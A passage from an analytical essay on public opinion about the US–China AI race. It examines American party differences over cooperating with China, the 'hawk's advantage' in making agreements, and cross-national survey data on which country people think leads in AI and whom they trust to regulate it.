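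Americans were already unsure in 2018 whether the United States and China would cooperate on AI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on several AI problems, the average answer ranged from 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48 percent for making AI systems follow human values.

No pollster seems to have published party figures on a *joint* slowdown of AI development. In the September 2026 poll that Goddard summarized, people weighed slowing down against potentially falling behind, a danger that a slowdown by both countries would reduce. A pollster could tell half of the respondents that only the United States would slow down, and the other half that China had agreed to slow down too and accept inspections. If China's agreement raised Republican support much more than Democratic support, fear of falling behind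 would explain much of the party gap. If it barely raised Republican support, Republicans might dislike the slowdown itself or distrust the inspections.

### Does it matter who makes the agreement?

Voters may accept an agreement with China more readily from a president known for being tough on it. Political scientists call this the *hawk's advantage*. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist before he visited China in 1972.

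In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea in survey experiments and found that hawks drew less public disapproval than doves for beginning reconciliation with a foreign enemy. According to an account of the research on Good Authority, a political science site, making a peaceful gesture instead of keeping things as they were increased disapproval of a dovish president by 35 points and of a hawkish one by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk.

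When a peace gesture failed, both the hawkish and the dovish president lost support, but the dove lost significantly more. When it succeeded, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. PoliSciData's summary gives two reasons: voters trust a peace initiative more when it comes from a hawk, and they often conclude that a hawk who negotiates must really be a moderate.

If this carries over to AI, a Republican president could sign an AI agreement with China with less political backlash than a Democrat would face. In the Third Way poll, Republicans led Democrats by 4 points on whom voters trusted to manage relations with China, and Sagatelova and Guha think many voters see Democrats as weak on the subject. Voters might suspect a Democratic president who proposed the same inspections and limits of giving too much away.

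But voters may also respond to a leader's party, apart from any hawkish reputation. Some Democrats might reject any agreement Trump signed, and some Republicans might accept one only because he signed it. The experiments also concerned reconciliation with an enemy, which could be as simple as withdrawing troops. An AI agreement would be harder for voters to judge because it would depend on checking what happens inside data centers.

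Republicans' recent shift toward cooperation with China may not be due to a hawk's advantage, the greater ease with which hawkish leaders win support for conciliation. Trump has moved toward engagement since he met Xi in May 2026, and by July the share of Republicans favoring cooperation had risen by about 11 points in a year. But MAGA supporters, the Republicans closest to Trump, were the most opposed to cooperation, and feelings toward China had also been warming in every party. Kafura reports that between 2024 and 2026 the average rating of China on a 0-to-100 scale rose from 20 to 31 among Republicans and from 29 to 45 among Democrats.

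Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) reports that favorable opinions of China rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent by late March 2026, mainly because of Democrats. This rise came before Trump's Beijing summit, so the summit can't have started the trend. The summit may have helped extend the trend to Republicans, or they may just have followed later.

The hawk's advantage also applies only at home. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue that a hawk who makes a conciliatory gesture may be at a disadvantage abroad, which could cancel the benefit with voters. A Chinese official who has heard Trump promise "unchallenged" dominance in AI has reason to doubt an offer of joint safety work. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article in *International Security*, notes that most international rivalries include at least one leader who faces no meaningful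 electoral check. Xi is such a leader, so research on voters covers only one side of any bargain between him and Trump.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their White House summit in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel between their governments, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. But Trump continued to reject joint AI work and global regulation, including when the two met again in November.

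A Republican who takes cues from Trump could therefore support the channel and oppose anything more ambitious. The channel lets the governments warn each other about accidents without either giving up its lead, so support for it is weak evidence that voters would accept limits on American AI if a hawk proposed them.

Few polls cover the talks. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) describes a survey from November 20–23 in which 28 percent of Americans called China an enemy, 32 percent unfriendly, 17 percent friendly and 4 percent an ally. The division over the meeting may have as much to do with Vladimir Putin as with Xi, and it doesn't measure views on AI. Nobody seems to have published party figures on the AI channel, and the larger polls on cooperation predate the September summit.

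### Which attitudes predict policy support?

RAND's spring 2025 survey offers a partial test of whether wanting an American lead in AI and fearing a Chinese one makes people reject international control of the technology. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report that respondents were asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

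People who valued American leadership in AI more, on a scale from 0 to 10, were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Concern about a Chinese lead, rated on the same scale, was not significantly related to choosing one. Both estimates hold age, income, sex and the perceived importance of monitoring AI constant.

Those results are weaker evidence of support for cooperation than they seem. The model compares each option with "none of the above", and people who valued American leadership were more likely to choose every other option, including a foreign government. Much of that pattern may exist only because people who care about AI are more likely to have an opinion about who should run it.

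Comparing a multinational partnership with the US government is more informative. In this type of model, subtracting one option's coefficient from another's shows how an attitude shifts people between the two. For concern about a Chinese lead, the coefficients are −0.046 for a multinational partnership and 0.135 for the US government, so one more point of concern multiplies the odds of choosing the partnership over the government by:

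e^(−0.046 − 0.135) = e^(−0.181) ≈ 0.83

The odds of choosing international control over control by one's own government fall by about 17 percent for each point of fear of a Chinese lead. They fall by about 7 percent for each point of importance placed on American leadership, but that decrease could be due to chance. People who fear a Chinese lead seem to lean toward their own government when they choose between the two, though they don't reject international control outright.

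Sargent and colleagues didn't include party identity in their model. Adding it might change the result, since Republicans worry more about China and, in 2025, trusted the federal government more on AI.

The next table separates links that researchers have tested from links that people tend to assume. The tested links are associations, so they don't prove that the attitude causes the policy view.

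| Attitude | Policy view | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkishness | Military AI is appropriate | Predicts more support |
| Trust in China | Military AI is appropriate | No clear link |
| Willingness to give up some sovereignty | Rules for AI should be international | Predicts more support |
| Fear of a Chinese lead | The US government, rather than a multinational partnership, should run advanced AI | Appears to predict more support |
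| Importance of an American lead | The US should ban chip exports | Assumed |
| Fear of a Chinese lead | The US should stay out of an AI treaty | Assumed |
| Distrust of the opposing party | The US should reject an AI agreement which that party signs | Assumed |

American Compass could test the assumption about chip exports with its existing data, because it asked the same voters about both the AI race and chip sales. Half called winning the race at least somewhat important, and 58 percent wanted a total ban on those sales. Between 8 and 50 percent of voters could hold both views, and 29 percent would if the views were unrelated. If the overlap within each party were much higher than unrelated views would produce, the desire to win would help predict support for the ban, even after accounting for Republicans being more likely to hold each view.

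## Attitudes outside the United States

Most people live in a country with no realistic chance of leading in AI. They can decide whether they would rather put up with an American or a Chinese lead, or whether their country should try to depend on neither. No survey seems to have asked Europeans, Canadians, Taiwanese, South Koreans or Indians which country they would prefer to lead. Pollsters have asked who is ahead and whom people trust, but have rarely published the answers by party.

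### Choosing from third place

A hospital manager in Hamburg who wants an AI system to summarize patients' records could rent an American model over the internet. She would get the best model available, but an American company or president could cut her off. She could instead download a Chinese open-weights model and run it on the hospital's own computers. That would keep the records in the building, but she would depend on a Chinese company for the next version. Or she could pay for a European model that may not be as good.

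Someone might believe that China is ahead in AI, hope that America catches up, and buy European products. A pollster who asked about only one of these would learn little about the other two.

### Who people think is ahead

Public First polled people in 15 countries in June 2026, according to Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Eight were advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven were emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam).

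Respondents in 11 of 15 countries saw China as the leader in AI, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. In Germany, only 23 percent of respondents put the United States first.

Reports differ on how many respondents put China ahead. The Next Web reported "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries. But Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40 per cent", so China may have come first in some countries without a majority.

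The news coverage names no client who paid for the poll, and it doesn't quote the question. Chen describes the question as one about "AI capability and innovation", while Dahlkamp writes of the "dominant AI superpower", which sounds more like a question about power. (Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic funds.)

The American results are a reason to be careful with the percentages. In Public First's poll, 51 percent of Americans put their own country ahead and 24 percent put China ahead. Later that month, Pew Research Center found that 12 percent put the United States ahead and 36 percent put China ahead. Half of Pew's respondents said "about equal" or "not sure", which could explain why so few chose the United States. It can't explain why more chose China than in Public First's poll, because removing those two options should have left China's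 share at 36 percent or raised it. The samples or the questions must have differed in some other way.

### Seeing China ahead without trusting it

Pew Research Center also asked people in 24 other countries its 2025 question about trust in AI regulators, and included a question about their own country. The table shows answers from ten of these countries alongside Public First's results from a year later.

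| | Leader in AI, according to respondents (Public First) | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the U.S. | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | China | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| France | China | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Germany | China | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Poland | China | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | China | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Indonesia | China | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
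| Mexico | China | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| India | United States | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Japan | United States | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | not polled | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |

People in different countries can agree that China leads in AI but differ on whether they trust it to regulate AI. Poles think China leads, but 13 percent trust it, the same share as in the United States. Indonesians also think China leads, and nearly two-thirds trust it. In France, if at least 40 percent think China is ahead and 17 percent trust it, then at least 23 percent think it is ahead without trusting it. That minimum is rough because the two figures come from surveys taken a year apart.

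Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China, so people there may be reluctant to admit that it leads. But dislike can't be the whole explanation, because the French and the Poles trust China even less than Indians do and still rank it first.

Trust in China looks higher in Pew's next survey, described in Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). The survey covered 37 countries, but it compared trust in China, the United States and the EU in only 12 countries and regions, according to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 percent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the EU (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). China came first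 in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

The median for China in 2025 was 27 percent, but the two medians come from different sets of countries, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend. Some of the difference may still reflect a real change in opinion, since Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found that general opinion of China had improved across 20 countries while opinion of the United States had worsened.

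China's net trust score of −8 in Public First's poll is probably a little too low, because people favor their own country's models and the firm polled Japan and the United States but not China. Suppose each country counted equally and Chinese respondents would have given their own models a score of +60. China's average would then have been:

(15 × (−8) + 60)/16 ≈ −4

That is still far below the American score of +16.

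### Depending on neither

Many people would like their country to rely on itself. In Public First's poll, more than three-quarters said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, The Next Web reports. But most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They may want independence, but not enough to use a worse product, or they may think that one person's choice of chatbot makes no difference. Neither explanation shows how much they would want their government to spend on independence.

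Countries can also set their own rules for AI much more easily than they can develop their own models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 81 percent of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 percent in the United States, the lowest share of any country in the survey. Singapore can regulate foreign models without building its own, so Singaporeans who trust their government's rules may be quite content with American or Chinese models.

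Public First also asked people in 24 EU countries in June 2026 whether the EU should move closer to the United States or to China. Politico reports that respondents leaned toward the United States in nine countries and toward China in eight, and were about evenly split in seven. In 14 countries, "I don't know" was the most common answer. The question covered relations in general, so a Pole could want closer ties with the United States for military protection and still use Chinese AI. Seb Wride, who runs the firm's opinion research, said Europeans see distance from the United States as achievable but reliance on China as "more of a necessity". If he is right, some Europeans would accept a Chinese lead in AI because they see no way to avoid it.

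### Left, right and governing parties

Pew's 2025 survey has the best data on differences by political leaning. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did.

| Trust the U.S. to regulate AI | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15% | 53% | 38 points |
| Canada | 21% | 47% | 26 points |
| United States | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
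| Spain | 21% | 45% | 24 points |
| United Kingdom | 29% | 46% | 17 points |
| Germany | 24% | 41% | 17 points |
| France | 16% | 27% | 11 points |

(In the American row, "left" means liberals and "right" means conservatives.)

Australians were more divided over American regulation of AI than Americans were. Pew interviewed people outside the United States from January to April 2025, as Trump returned to office, so left-wing Australians may have been judging him. But the right in many of the countries surveyed has long been friendlier to the United States, whoever is president. Pew could separate these explanations by repeating the question under a Democratic president, when the gap should shrink or reverse if it depends on Trump.

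Pew reports no left–right pattern for trust in China to regulate AI like the one for trust in the United States, and age matters more. In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54 percent of the younger group did, compared with 21 percent of the older group.

Data by party exist mainly for supporters of Europe's right-wing populist parties. Among Germans with a favorable view of Alternative for Germany, 43 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of other Germans. Supporters of Alternative for Germany, National Rally in France, Reform UK and Vox in Spain trusted the United States more than other people in their countries did. None of these figures measure whom the supporters want to lead in AI.

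The American party gap over AI's dangers may not exist in the same form in Europe. In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) uses a nine-country survey to argue that left-wing hostility to AI exists in Britain and the United States but not in continental Europe. Between 41 and 45 percent of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits, so parties there could still shape opinion.

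Taiwan would be an especially good place to study how party identity relates to attitudes toward a Chinese lead in AI. It makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and its two main parties disagree above all about how to deal with China. Neither Public First's 15-country survey nor Pew's 25-country survey included it.

### Chinese opinion

Surveys of what Chinese people think about AI are scarce. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two leading universities, in April 2024. They recruited the students through message boards open only to current students. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 percent agreed.

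Some of the 61 percent who disagreed may have been pessimists who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did. There can't have been many, because 80 percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm. At least 41 percent must have both disagreed and expected more good than harm. Although the students supported cooperation, 43 percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, and 35 percent supported one.

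The students might answer differently now. They took the survey nine months before DeepSeek released R1, when American models had a clearer lead, and people in the country that is behind have less to lose from cooperation. Corvino and Li also didn't ask whether China should lead, and a student can want joint safety work and still want China to win.

Fear may have affected the answers too. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the results on both regulation and cooperation matched the government's position, so students unsure whether anyone was watching had a safe answer.

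Later research adds little. Chinese respondents in the conjoint experiment of December 2025 preferred national AI rules, but this doesn't contradict the students' views, since two governments can cooperate while each writes its own rules. No one seems to have published a survey of how Chinese people would feel about an American lead.

### Why party identity can't be studied there in the same way

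The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and the few other legal parties accept its leadership. Because no opposing party could take power, researchers cannot ask Chinese respondents which party would handle AI better or measure their dislike of the other side's voters. Researchers also cannot run an experiment on party cues, which requires two parties that people are free to follow. They could only compare a message attributed to the government with an unattributed one or one attributed to a foreigner.

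Comparing Chinese Communist Party members with everyone else in China wouldn't show whether party loyalty affects attitudes toward the AI race. The party selects its members, who number about 100 million, and many join to help their careers. If members were keener on winning the race, the reason could be their education or ambition rather than loyalty.

Researchers can reduce the effect of fear on survey answers with a *list experiment*. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would not mind if America stayed ahead in AI." If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted to it. This method could estimate how many people privately depart from the official line, but there would still be no opposing party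 to compare them with.

### Which American findings can be compared

Pew asked about trust in regulators in all 25 countries, so that question allows the most direct comparison. In most of them, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their own country to regulate AI than other people did. The gap between Republicans and Democrats under Trump fits that pattern, so it isn't unique to American politics. The age difference also appears in the United States, where younger adults trust China more than older adults do.

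Answers about slowing AI down are harder to compare across countries. In Public First's poll, majorities in nearly every country supported a pause on AI development, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. But an American who supports a pause may be risking her country's lead, while a Canadian has no such lead to risk and might even hope that a pause would let Canada catch up. Equal support in the two countries therefore wouldn't show that Canadians were as willing as Americans to make sacrifices for safety.

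The U.S. findings that depend most on the two-party system are those about the opposing party. A German Green voter might trust her own party most on AI, tolerate the Social Democrats or Christian Democrats, and fear only Alternative for Germany. Her party could also govern in a coalition with one she dislikes. Grace and Owen, the two Democrats who disagreed about whether party or country mattered more, only had to compare two possible governments. A pollster offering a German the same choice would have to name the coalition.
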